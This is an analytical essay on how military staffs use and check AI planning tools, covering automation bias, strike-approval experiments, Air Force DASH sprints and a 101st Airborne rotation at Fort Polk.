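The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, about what guessing would achieve. People who are guessing lose little by following an adviser. But after adjusting for practice scores, the researchers still estimated that cadets followed wrong advice in 8.3 per cent of the rounds where they received it, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public.

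The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the evidence, and the article describes the cadets' errors as trusting "a mistaken chatbot", although the experiment did not include one. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the military as a whole. A major with 15 years' service and no course in AI might do worse than the cadets, or better because of experience with bad advice from other sources.

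The task was also far simpler than planning. A cadet had a few seconds, two possible answers and a guide to the right one, and could not ask the adviser anything. A staff comparing two river crossings has hours and can ask questions, but has no answer guide. The experiment tested only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, may matter more in planning. For example, a staff might never check the canal bridge because the tool didn't mention it.

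### Approving strikes

The best evidence of algorithm aversion among military personnel comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. They rebuilt the interface of an AI system used for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* (2025), the team had considered in advance that officers might either defer to AI because it seemed objective or trust it less because of its limits and doubts about who would answer for its errors.

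Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that study participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap, and the team found no evidence of automation bias. According to the study's abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Neither summary gives the size of the gap.

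According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, but the strike scenarios in the second also showed three pieces of source data. If that is right, the added information was closer to ordinary intelligence reporting than to an explanation of how the algorithm worked. That would be encouraging for planning tools, because a tool can show a staff its sources even when nobody can explain its weights.

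Making people less averse to an AI's advice does not necessarily make them rely on it better. Suppose participants approve 60 per cent of strikes recommended by humans and 50 per cent of those recommended by the AI. The gap would disappear if approval of the AI's recommendations rose to 60 per cent, approval of the humans' fell to 50, or both moved to 55. The first change would mean more strikes and the second fewer. Any of the three could make decisions better or worse, depending on which strikes people approved.

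To show that participants relied on the AI more appropriately, the experiment would need to include both clearly justified and clearly unjustified strikes, and the information should raise approval of the justified ones and lower approval of the others. The published summaries report that participants treated human and AI recommendations differently, which is good evidence that the source influenced them. The summaries do not show that the AI's advice was good, so "aversion" may partly be justified caution. An officer who hesitates when a machine recommends a strike that could kill many civilians may be doing what the law requires, and the mistake may be to hesitate less when a human recommends the same strike.

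Some people make the same decisions with the machine as without it, neither trusting it too much nor rejecting it. The Australian Army Research Centre reports experiments in which AI-generated inputs made no detectable difference to battlefield decisions, apparently because people were confident in what they could see for themselves. Planners at a headquarters seldom see the ground, so they have less evidence of their own to weigh against a tool's advice and may well be easier to sway.

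### Why people may behave differently at work

These experiments seem to conflict with reports from Gaza. Another comment under Schneier's post quotes *Black Box Warfare* on reports that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli AI system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and her colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had chosen to accept.

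If that is right, studying individual operators will miss much of the problem, because they may be following a policy that relies on the machine too much. Experiments also give participants a manageable number of cases, while an army may have to deal with far more. Shereshevsky gives the example of an AI system that produces fifty targets a day, where a human process might find a hundred in a year. An officer who reviewed fifty targets in a ten-hour shift would have twelve minutes for each.

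In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) divide the causes of over-reliance into three levels: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Their example at the user level is Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested its Autopilot system in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed exits while absorbed in emails and calls. For technical design, they use Airbus and Boeing cockpits to argue that a poor interface can mislead even highly trained pilots.

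At the third level, they contrast the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose organisation favoured the machine, with the Navy's Aegis, whose organisation favoured the human. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to automation errors and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the system's automated settings.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin treat the *Vincennes* disaster as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct output from Aegis. Wood, however, quoted a source that blamed overconfidence in the system. If the crew misinterpreted the data, as the official inquiry found, neither explanation fits well, and trying to change how much they trusted Aegis would not have helped.

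Better tools may make people check less. Kahn and her colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Complacency could cancel out the benefit of a better model, as could unfamiliarity with a new version.

Users of language models show signs of this too. In January, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school found that users spent less and less time checking the models' results or using their own judgement (reported in Defense One, 2026). Users may therefore question a tool less when it has a good record, and the case for interactive tools depends on that questioning.

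### Making officers answer first

Designers can try to interrupt this habit with cognitive forcing, which means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept a machine's advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One made people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and the third showed it only if they asked. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy thinking hard. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an armed force that chose its tools by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective ones.

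In COA comparison, this could work as follows:

1. Each staff section privately scores the northern and southern crossings against the commander's criteria and writes down one fact that would change its mind.
2. The chief of staff collects the scores before anyone sees the tool's ranking.
3. The tool displays its own scores next to the staff's.
4. The staff discusses the largest differences and records why it changed any score.

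If the sections work at the same time and take 20 minutes, the first step uses about 2 per cent of the brigade's 16 hours. Private scoring also stops junior officers from copying the commander's preference, which no software change could guarantee.

The cadet experiment used this design, since every participant answered before seeing the advice. The cadets' low rate of automation bias may therefore partly reflect the order of the task, and officers who see a finished recommendation first might show more of it. Answering first may also have made the cadets reluctant to change their answer, whether it was right or wrong. Forcing officers to commit to an answer first may therefore make them less likely to accept bad advice but more likely to reject good advice, particularly if they have defended their choice in front of colleagues.

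Answering first also did not protect people in the loan experiment by He and colleagues, where those with the GPT-4 chat usually abandoned a right answer when the AI gave a different one. A fluent conversation with the AI can undo the benefit of making a judgement first, so the staff have reason to examine the tool's figures and sources before asking it for arguments supporting its recommendation.

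Kahn and her colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to examine and independently verify the output. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. A tool might apply these findings by requiring the logistics officer to enter a travel time from an independent source before it reveals its own. That would take longer than ticking a box marked "reviewed", but it would give the staff a second estimate to compare with the tool's.

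The delay is easiest to judge against the errors it prevents. In the earlier example, the staff with fluent explanations accepted 60 good plans and 12 bad ones. Suppose answering first reduces these numbers to 54 and 5, and adds 20 minutes to each of the 100 decisions. The staff then spends about 33 more hours to avoid seven bad plans, or nearly five hours for each, and also rejects six more good ones. Five hours is well worth spending to avoid a failed river crossing, but perhaps not to avoid a late convoy. A headquarters could reserve the procedure for decisions that are hard to reverse.

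### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called evaluative AI. The user suggests a hypothesis, such as "the southern site is better", and the tool supplies the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. The user can examine other hypotheses in the same way. Miller wants to support the way people already weigh options, whereas a conventional decision aid gives them a conclusion to accept or reject.

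For the river crossing, the display might look like this:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Northern crossing | Good roads; trucks arrive in darkness | The enemy can see the site; the plan relies on smoke |
| Southern crossing | Woods hide the site | One poor track; trucks arrive after dawn unless engineers repair it |

The design gives users no recommendation they could approve without scrutiny, and the commander has to decide how much concealment is worth compared with speed instead of relying on a hidden weight in the software. The design also suits COA comparison well, because the staff has only two or three options to compare and has already agreed on the criteria.

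It suits COA development less well. Nobody can propose and examine every order in which twelve companies could cross the bridge, so the staff would still need an optimiser for that. The staff may also never suggest the best option. If every officer thinks of just the two obvious sites, a tool that responds only to their hypotheses may never show them a ford 15 kilometres away. A designer could let the tool add options to the list without ranking them.

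Even without making a recommendation, the tool influences the staff by selecting the evidence they see. If it listed four points in favour of the southern site and one against, it would steer them almost as firmly as a recommendation would. The evidence may also be wrong, like the outdated load limit of the canal bridge. Each item needs a source and a date so that the engineer can challenge it.

A fair test would randomly assign staffs to one of three versions of the same tool. The first would give a recommendation and answer questions, the second would require the staff to score the options before seeing the recommendation, and the third would show only evidence. All staffs would work through the same problems, and the researchers would plant errors in the tool's analysis of some of them. Because the third version makes no recommendation, the researchers would compare the versions by how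 often staffs chose the better option, both when the analysis was sound and when it was flawed, and by how long they took. Asking officers which version they trusted most would help predict which one they would keep using, but would not establish whether it was the right one to use.

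## Checking a plan the staff did not build

Whichever tool a staff uses, someone has to check that the plan is viable, meaning that the brigade could carry it out given its fuel, time and forces and the weather. Checking viability is different from understanding the plan. A logistics officer can add up the fuel needed for the southern crossing, compare it with the brigade's stocks and approve the plan without knowing that the route was chosen for concealment. A short program could do the same sum. The officers who devised the crossing may understand it thoroughly and still get the fuel wrong.

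A viable plan may still be a bad one. Staying on the near bank and doing nothing is viable, but it won't take the road junction. Gallitelli warns planners against relying too heavily on numbers, and viability is a tempting number to rely on because it is easy to count.

### Building a plan and reviewing one

Officers who build a course of action learn from the versions that fail. They try sending the tanks first, see that this would ruin the track for the bridging trucks, and move the tanks to the back. The finished order contains only the sequence that worked. Someone who reads it learns that the tanks go last, but not why moving them forward would be a mistake.

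Building a plan also makes the staff sections argue with each other. In *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), Weist and Kepley acknowledge the worry that a language model's tidy text can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have exposed through friction and debate.

Soldiers have long valued planning for its effect on the planners. ComplexDiscovery's *The Great Prompter Has a Plan for Everything* recalls Dwight Eisenhower's 1957 distinction between worthless plans and indispensable planning, and adds that a polished plan is no longer proof that anyone did the planning. The blog post *In preparing for battle, I have always found that plans are useless* (2017) quotes Eisenhower's reasoning that emergencies are unexpected by definition, so they won't happen the way anyone planned. If he was right, a staff that receives a perfect plan without having done any planning misses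 the more valuable part.

Wilcox and Metcalf want staff officers to "own" a plan, because a person will brief it and answer for the consequences. They advise officers to think about a problem before consulting a tool, since the first plan a group sees can keep its later ideas close to that plan. The team that nearly lost its war game with Donovan had asked for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. Wilcox and Metcalf also tell officers to stop using a tool whenever it starts to erode their understanding. That is good advice but hard to follow, because people tend to overrate their understanding. Scheduling a time for officers to explain the plan with the screen off would work better than waiting for them to feel confused.

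The argument can be taken too far, because armies routinely use plans that the people carrying them out did not build. Battalions receive the brigade's order, and the night shift runs the day shift's plan. They learn the plan by planning their own part, rehearsing, and questioning the people who wrote it. Those people remember what they tried and rejected, but when a machine produced the plan, there may be nobody in the headquarters who knows this. If an officer thinks to ask, a solver can recover some of that knowledge by testing a rejected option.

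Officers therefore learn a plan least well by reading it. They learn more from a war game, because they have to work out what each unit would do next. A staff could also rebuild the riskiest part by hand to learn it well, without having to build the rest. The engineer and the logistics officer might spend 40 minutes scheduling the first six hours at the southern bridge without looking at the tool's timetable, and then compare their schedule with the tool's. Any difference would come from either a mistake by the tool or something the officers had missed.

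### The case for letting the machine build

The reply is that building a plan takes hours that officers could spend on judgement. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, expects AI to take over technical and tactical detail so that people can concentrate on larger choices, such as complying with the law of war. She thinks having a human "in the loop" is a false comfort if that person merely sits in front of a machine.

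Kahn's best example is the catapult launch on American aircraft carriers. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can, and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The pilot remains responsible and watches the launch closely.

But a catapult launch is the same short task every time, and its result is obvious within seconds. The Navy has had thousands of launches to learn when it can trust the computer, while a brigade makes too few river crossings to build such a record. The example supports letting a computer set the bridge timetable, which is also a narrow task and easy to check, much more strongly than it supports letting one choose where to cross.

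The reply also depends on officers spending the time they save on judgement. A headquarters could just as easily use that time to produce more plans. Two sets of American trials in 2025 and 2026 had different results on this point.

### The Air Force's sprints in 2025

The US Air Force has compared planning with and without machine assistance in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software developers watch crews of battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The developers then write tools to help with a narrow task and improve them with the crews' advice. The crews have minutes to work where a brigade staff has hours, so the sprints are better evidence about checking options quickly than about the full military decision-making process.

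The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first sprint, which brought American and Canadian operators together with developers. Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist quoted in the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, said average decision time fell sevenfold.

DASH 2, in July 2025, covered matching weapons to targets. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force says the software took roughly 8 seconds to generate courses of action, while the operators took 16 minutes. The software produced ten options and the operators produced three.

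Some of the machine's options would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software recommended without accounting for cloud. The weapon might have been an excellent choice on a clear day, and someone who checked only range and availability would have approved it. Claude partly blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to include factors such as cloud.

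The official figures are harder to interpret. Cutting 16 minutes to 8 seconds is a 120-fold gain, but Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the programme, told DefenseScoop in *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines were 16 times faster. He also said they produced 30 times as many solutions, but ten options are only about three times as many as three. The figures may come from different tools or measure different stages of the work. For instance, a sixteenfold gain would cut 16 minutes to one, and that minute might include time for an operator to choose.

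Ohlund said that the software made errors about as often as people did. One company could have raised its share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 by fixing a single algorithm. That one fault therefore caused at least two thirds of the tool's bad recommendations, so a crew using the unfixed version would have met the same mistake repeatedly.

The tools often gave reasons for their rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave battle managers more confidence, but not whether it helped them catch bad options. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger said that the exercise made him think of space and naval equipment he would not normally consider, but that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. Like the Marine Corps students working outside their specialties, he would benefit most from the tool's advice on unfamiliar systems, where he was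 also least able to check it.

DASH 3 came closer to staff planning in September 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had to devise complete courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, Henley reports that the tools took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

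### Why 97 per cent is not the whole result

The 97 per cent is the result for the best of several tools. Ohlund told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, that the company behind that tool had put all the data into a common form, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance. People and software had received the same briefing package of about 20 pages. A headquarters at war would have to do this preparation itself, from late and contradictory reports, and any fair comparison with the 19 minutes would have to include the time it took.

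The organisers also made the problems hard for people. They chose tasks outside the operators' normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. The operators normally work on classified networks with real performance data, but here they had only unclassified approximations. Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the best software retained it all. A staff of experienced planners working on familiar problems would probably have scored well above 48 per cent.

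Weather is the most important omission. The simulation could not fully represent it, so people added it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. DASH 3 therefore did not properly test whether the tools had overcome the kind of mistake that Claude described after DASH 2. Ohlund also said his team saw no hallucinations, or invented facts, but a tool can recommend an infrared weapon in cloud without inventing anything if it fails to account for the weather.

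Even so, a tool that handles 20 pages of data better than a stressed crew is valuable. These operators produced viable options less than half the time, so they might also have missed errors in the machine's options. Recognising a mistake is often easier than avoiding one, particularly with the data sheet open, but the sprint's published results don't show how many bad options the operators caught.

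Ohlund cautioned that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs to use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's model. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, called some of the machine's output "80% solutions" and said that this increased her trust. The missing 20 per cent could be a refuelling time or the main point of the mission, and a crew has to know which before it can finish the plan.

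### Joined-up tools in 2026

At an event in May 2026, the Air Force combined three tools. One recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and the last added supporting aircraft and other help to complete the course of action. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* describes airmen and Space Force members testing the software's logic and reporting its limits to developers sitting behind them.

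Joining tools makes checking harder. If three tools are each right 97 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and any error spoils the result, about 91 per cent of the final plans are sound (0.97³). At 90 per cent each, only about 73 per cent are. An officer who sees only the finished course of action may be unable to tell which tool went wrong, especially as different companies wrote them.

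Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes each. The team used the time it saved to do more tasks, so the event offers little support for the idea that faster planning leaves more time for thought. In a fight, completing six urgent tasks may well be the right choice, but a commander who wants more thought will have to set aside time for it.

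The choice may also pass to someone further from the planning. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that a battle manager doesn't have the authority to order a space or cyber operation, so prepares a "menu of decisions" for the commander who does. That commander would review options that no person built, recommended by someone who had also only reviewed them. Analysis of the event's data was still under way when Ohlund spoke.

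Another sprint followed in July. *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Henley, 2026) shows specialists analysing data on operators' workload. Rules of engagement changed during play in the scenarios, and Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards ambiguous problems without a perfect answer, in which people must weigh trade-offs (Henley, 2026). Such problems test judgement better, because knowing that a plan is viable isn't enough to decide which risk to accept.

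No published account of the sprints reports a measure of operators' understanding. In DASH 2 the Air Force measured the speed, quantity and quality of decisions, and its human-performance researchers collected data on performance, workload and teaming (Henley, in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). Operators can do well on all of these by accepting good recommendations they don't understand. The researchers could test understanding with little extra effort by asking operators, after each run, which assumption would make the chosen option fail if it were wrong.

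### How many options can a person check?

In DASH 2, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At two minutes each, an officer would need about ten hours to read one tool's solutions to a single problem and 200 hours to read all of that tool's solutions.

Checking even a short list of options can take up all the time the software saves. Ten options at two minutes each take 20 minutes, which is longer than the operators took to make their own plans in either sprint. If the officer checks only one option, using the software is much faster. The time saved therefore depends more on how many options a person has to read than on whether the software takes eight seconds or sixty.

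If the errors are independent and a share *v* of the options is viable, the chance that a list of *n* options contains at least one bad one is

*1 − vⁿ*

| Share of options that are viable | Chance of a bad one among 3 | Chance of a bad one among 10 | Expected number of bad ones among 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 9% | 26% | 9 |
| 90% | 27% | 65% | 30 |
| 70% | 66% | 97% | 90 |
| 48% | 89% | almost 100% | 156 |

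Even the best tool in DASH 3 would therefore put at least one unworkable option on about a quarter of its ten-item lists. A tool at 70 per cent would do so on almost every list.

A long list of options nearly always contains a usable one, and a bad option does no harm unless the staff picks it. Three human options, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, give the commander at least one viable plan 86 per cent of the time (1 − 0.52³). Ten machine options at 70 per cent each virtually always do. The list's usefulness therefore depends on whether the staff can tell the good options from the bad.

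Ranking the options can make checking them harder. A plan that ignores cloud looks faster than one that waits for the sky to clear, so a program that rewards speed will rank it higher. If 97 per cent of 300 options are viable, about nine are bad. If their mistakes make them look attractive, most of those nine could end up in the top ten from which the commander chooses.

Errors are seldom independent either, because options that rely on the same wrong fact fail together. In the extreme case, all ten options are good or all ten are bad. A tool that gets each option right 97 per cent of the time would then produce a list with a bad option only 3 per cent of the time, instead of the 26 per cent expected if errors were independent. But every option on those lists would be bad, so reading more of them wouldn't help.

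Software can do much of the routine checking. Suppose 90 of 300 options are bad, and a separate program that tests fuel, range and weather removes 81 of them. That leaves 219 options, nine of them bad. Ten options chosen at random from the 219 would include at least one bad one about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent without the check. The remaining errors would be those the program has no rule for, such as a route over the territory of an ally that will refuse permission. A designer could also group near-identical options, since 300 plans may be variations on five ideas. The officers could then spend their two minutes per option on five distinct plans, and have time left to discuss why one is better.

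### The 101st Airborne at Fort Polk

Colonel Bell's brigade of the 101st Airborne Division had people build its plans. In April 2026 it went to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where units fight a realistic mock battle against an opposing force based there. Three captains on the brigade's staff, Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, described for the Modern War Institute how the brigade planned.

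The lead plans officer worked out the courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer. In the twelfth hour of one planning cycle, he spent 20 minutes talking through a defensive operation, covering routes, positions, transitions and branches, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details. Software transcribed the conversation, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's order.

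The staff also used one AI tool to pull tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order, and others to draft timelines and update them when the plan changed. The captains say that within an hour of receiving the division's order, the brigade sent its battalions a full warning order, which gives units early notice so they can start preparing. The brigade took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete orders. The captains say this kept to the Army's one-third rule for a headquarters' planning time, which implies that about 69 hours were available for each operation.

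The brigade's executive officer, who runs the staff, also reversed the usual roles by having a tool write hard questions about the plan for the staff to answer at a meeting. One question was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. This avoids two problems with interactive tools, because officers don't have to think of every question themselves or rely on the tool to give faithful answers. If they can't answer a question, they have found a gap in either the plan or their understanding of it.

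Section chiefs found serious errors in the drafts, including wrong unit names, phase lines in reverse order and control measures that the tool had invented. (Phase lines and control measures are lines and points on the map that coordinate movement and fire.) Some calculated travel times were off by 30 to 60 minutes. The captains warn that any one of these errors could have led soldiers to fire on their own side or miss a rendezvous.

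They credit training and discipline for catching the errors. Having written the plan probably helped too, since an officer who has drawn the phase lines will notice when they appear in the wrong order. A staff reviewing a machine's plan would have no original to compare it with. Reversed phase lines would still look strange to an experienced officer, but a travel time that was 40 minutes too short might not.

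The captains could report only the errors that somebody found. To estimate how many were missed, a brigade could have two officers check the same draft separately. If one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 8 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they have found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if both officers tend to overlook the same kind of error, as they might well do with a travel time that is wrong but plausible.

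### What the rotation can and can't support

Bell, the commander, told reporters that a brigade in defence typically publishes its order at about the time the enemy's scouts arrive (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). This time, he said, the battalions were ready 72 hours ahead. They put in all the planned obstacles, rehearsed and added more, and their defence held against three chemical attacks and an attempt to breach it with robots. Bell also said that using AI for mission analysis and orders gave the staff more time for war-gaming.

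This supports the view that AI can free time for judgement, and unlike Sochia's team, the brigade appears to have used the time that way. But the time came from faster reading, drafting and formatting, and the officers still built the plan themselves. The rotation therefore does not show what a staff would gain or lose by letting a machine devise the courses of action.

All of this evidence comes from members of the brigade, and there is no comparison group. The captains say they were faster than most brigades but give no figures for the others. One of the captains was the brigade's innovation officer, and Bell had spent a year building AI into his staff's work. The defence may have held because of the extra rehearsals, or because this was a good brigade. The captains add that their tools ran on unclassified, well-connected networks that might not exist in a war.

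Bell and his captains also gave different reasons for keeping AI out of course-of-action development. Bell said that language models don't understand three-dimensional space, a technical limit that better models or a link to a map-based solver could remove within a year or two. The captains said the arrangement was correct under Army doctrine, because in this step a headquarters decides what will be decisive and how much risk to take. Their objection would apply even if the machine's plans were better, but their evidence can't show that it is right, because the brigade never tried using AI for this step.

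Weist and Kepley's experiment at the Army's staff college had a comparison group. Fourteen students did mission analysis by hand in about five hours. Two others built a set of AI agents and used them to do the same job in two hours, including an hour of setup. The work took roughly 70 officer-hours by hand and 4 with the agents.

Weist and Kepley rated the AI team's briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The AI team's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise. But its briefing lacked some items, including risk assessments, because nobody had put them in the agents' instructions. Weist and Kepley don't say whether they rated the briefings blind, so the ratings may reflect what they hoped to find.

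The comparison also leaves out what the students learned. In five hours, 14 students worked through the enemy, the ground and the mission, while two students ended their two hours with a briefing written by an agent that worked only from other agents' output, without direct access to the original documents. If those two then had to direct the battle with 12 colleagues, they would first need to teach their colleagues the situation. A half-hour briefing for 12 people would take six officer-hours, so the tool would still save a great deal of time. But the 12 officers would have listened to an analysis instead of doing one, and nobody tested how much that matters.

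### Smaller staffs that question the machine

Some writers want to use these savings to shrink the headquarters. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues that staffs have grown so much to handle air, space and information that extra people now add little except coordination problems, and that AI agents could make staffs both smaller and more effective. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, is too slow for a war with China and too exposed to Chinese attacks.

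"The Machine Staff", an October 2026 article in War on the Rocks, proposes a more careful version. It would cut the people who collect data and assemble briefings, but keep most of those who coordinate the work and are accountable for it. The cuts would start with the work of keeping running estimates. The remaining officers would be more experienced, and would spend their time questioning the machine's analysis instead of building their own. The article recommends that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters before going further.

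Survival is the strongest reason to let a machine build the plan with a smaller staff. A large command post has many vehicles and radios, so an enemy with drones can find it by sight or by its signals. A small staff can hide, move and split up more easily. That could justify some loss of understanding, since even a perfect understanding of the plan is no use if a missile hits the command post.

The evidence for cutting jobs is much stronger for some jobs than for others. At Fort Polk, AI did well at drafting orders and extracting tasks from documents, supervised by officers who knew what the result should say. The case for cutting the people who develop courses of action relies much more on DASH 3, where the data was carefully prepared and the tools weren't ready for use. "The Machine Staff" itself treats developing courses of action as harder to automate than routine production, because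 it requires interpretation.

The most serious long-term problem is the loss of skill. Officers can challenge a machine's plan because they have built many of their own, so a headquarters that stops building plans also stops training officers to challenge them. Suppose an officer has to build 20 plans before being able to find the weak points in someone else's. An officer who builds ten a year needs two years. If the machine builds four out of every five, the officer builds only two a year and needs ten years, which is far longer than a staff posting. The first small staffs would work well because their members had learned under the old system, and the lack of skill would appear only when those officers retired.

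Wilcox and Metcalf expect routine use of AI to weaken the judgement that officers build up over a career. Weist and Kepley reply that good tools could sharpen skills by freeing staff from rote work to frame problems creatively. Both are predictions, since neither the war games nor the staff college experiment followed officers long enough to measure a change in skill. The effect probably depends on the task. Few planners will get worse at their jobs because they stop formatting annexes, but timing a column over a bad road helps an officer spot a false timetable later.

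Training could replace some of the lost practice. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, recommends planning exercises supported by simulation, with compulsory periods of reflection to counter automation bias and strengthen independent judgement. A school can run a simulated crossing every week, so officers could get more practice than they do now. But they would have to build plans by hand in these exercises, or they would only practise approving them.

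Deception is a danger even if the software works perfectly. An enemy can set out dummy tanks and false radio signals, and all 300 options the tool builds for a problem could then rest on an armoured battalion that doesn't exist. Large human staffs fall for decoys too, and software may be better at noticing that a "tank" gives off no heat. But a small staff may not have time to work from other evidence, such as a scout's report that the ground is too soft for tanks. "The Machine Staff" points out that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision aids partly as a way to make up for weak officers, which would make those headquarters tempting targets for deception. An American staff that had let its officers' skills decline would be vulnerable too.

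The risk of network failure sets a firmer limit on how small a staff can be. The Fort Polk captains compare dependence on a commercial AI service to dependence on water or fuel, and they want staffs to rehearse planning without it. Suppose a plan takes 240 officer-hours by hand. Twenty officers can finish it in 12 hours, within the brigade's 16-hour deadline, but eight would need 30 hours, and the battalions would get their orders too late. If the work divides evenly, a staff needs at least 15 officers to meet the deadline without its tools, and more if the officers need time to sleep. Running models on the headquarters' own computers would make losing the service less likely, but the staff could still lose the computers.

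A commander could cut the staff below 15 by accepting a simpler plan when the tools fail, perhaps one with a single crossing site, no feint and a wider margin of time. The staff would have to know how to make such a plan by hand, so the pilot headquarters should practise it. The pilot should compare the small staff with one of normal size on the same problems, with decoys among the intelligence reports and the network off part of the time. The Army could then see how many bad plans each staff approved and how long each staff took to produce a workable order by hand. It should repeat the comparison after two years, when most of the officers will have moved on and their replacements will have learned to plan in the smaller staff.
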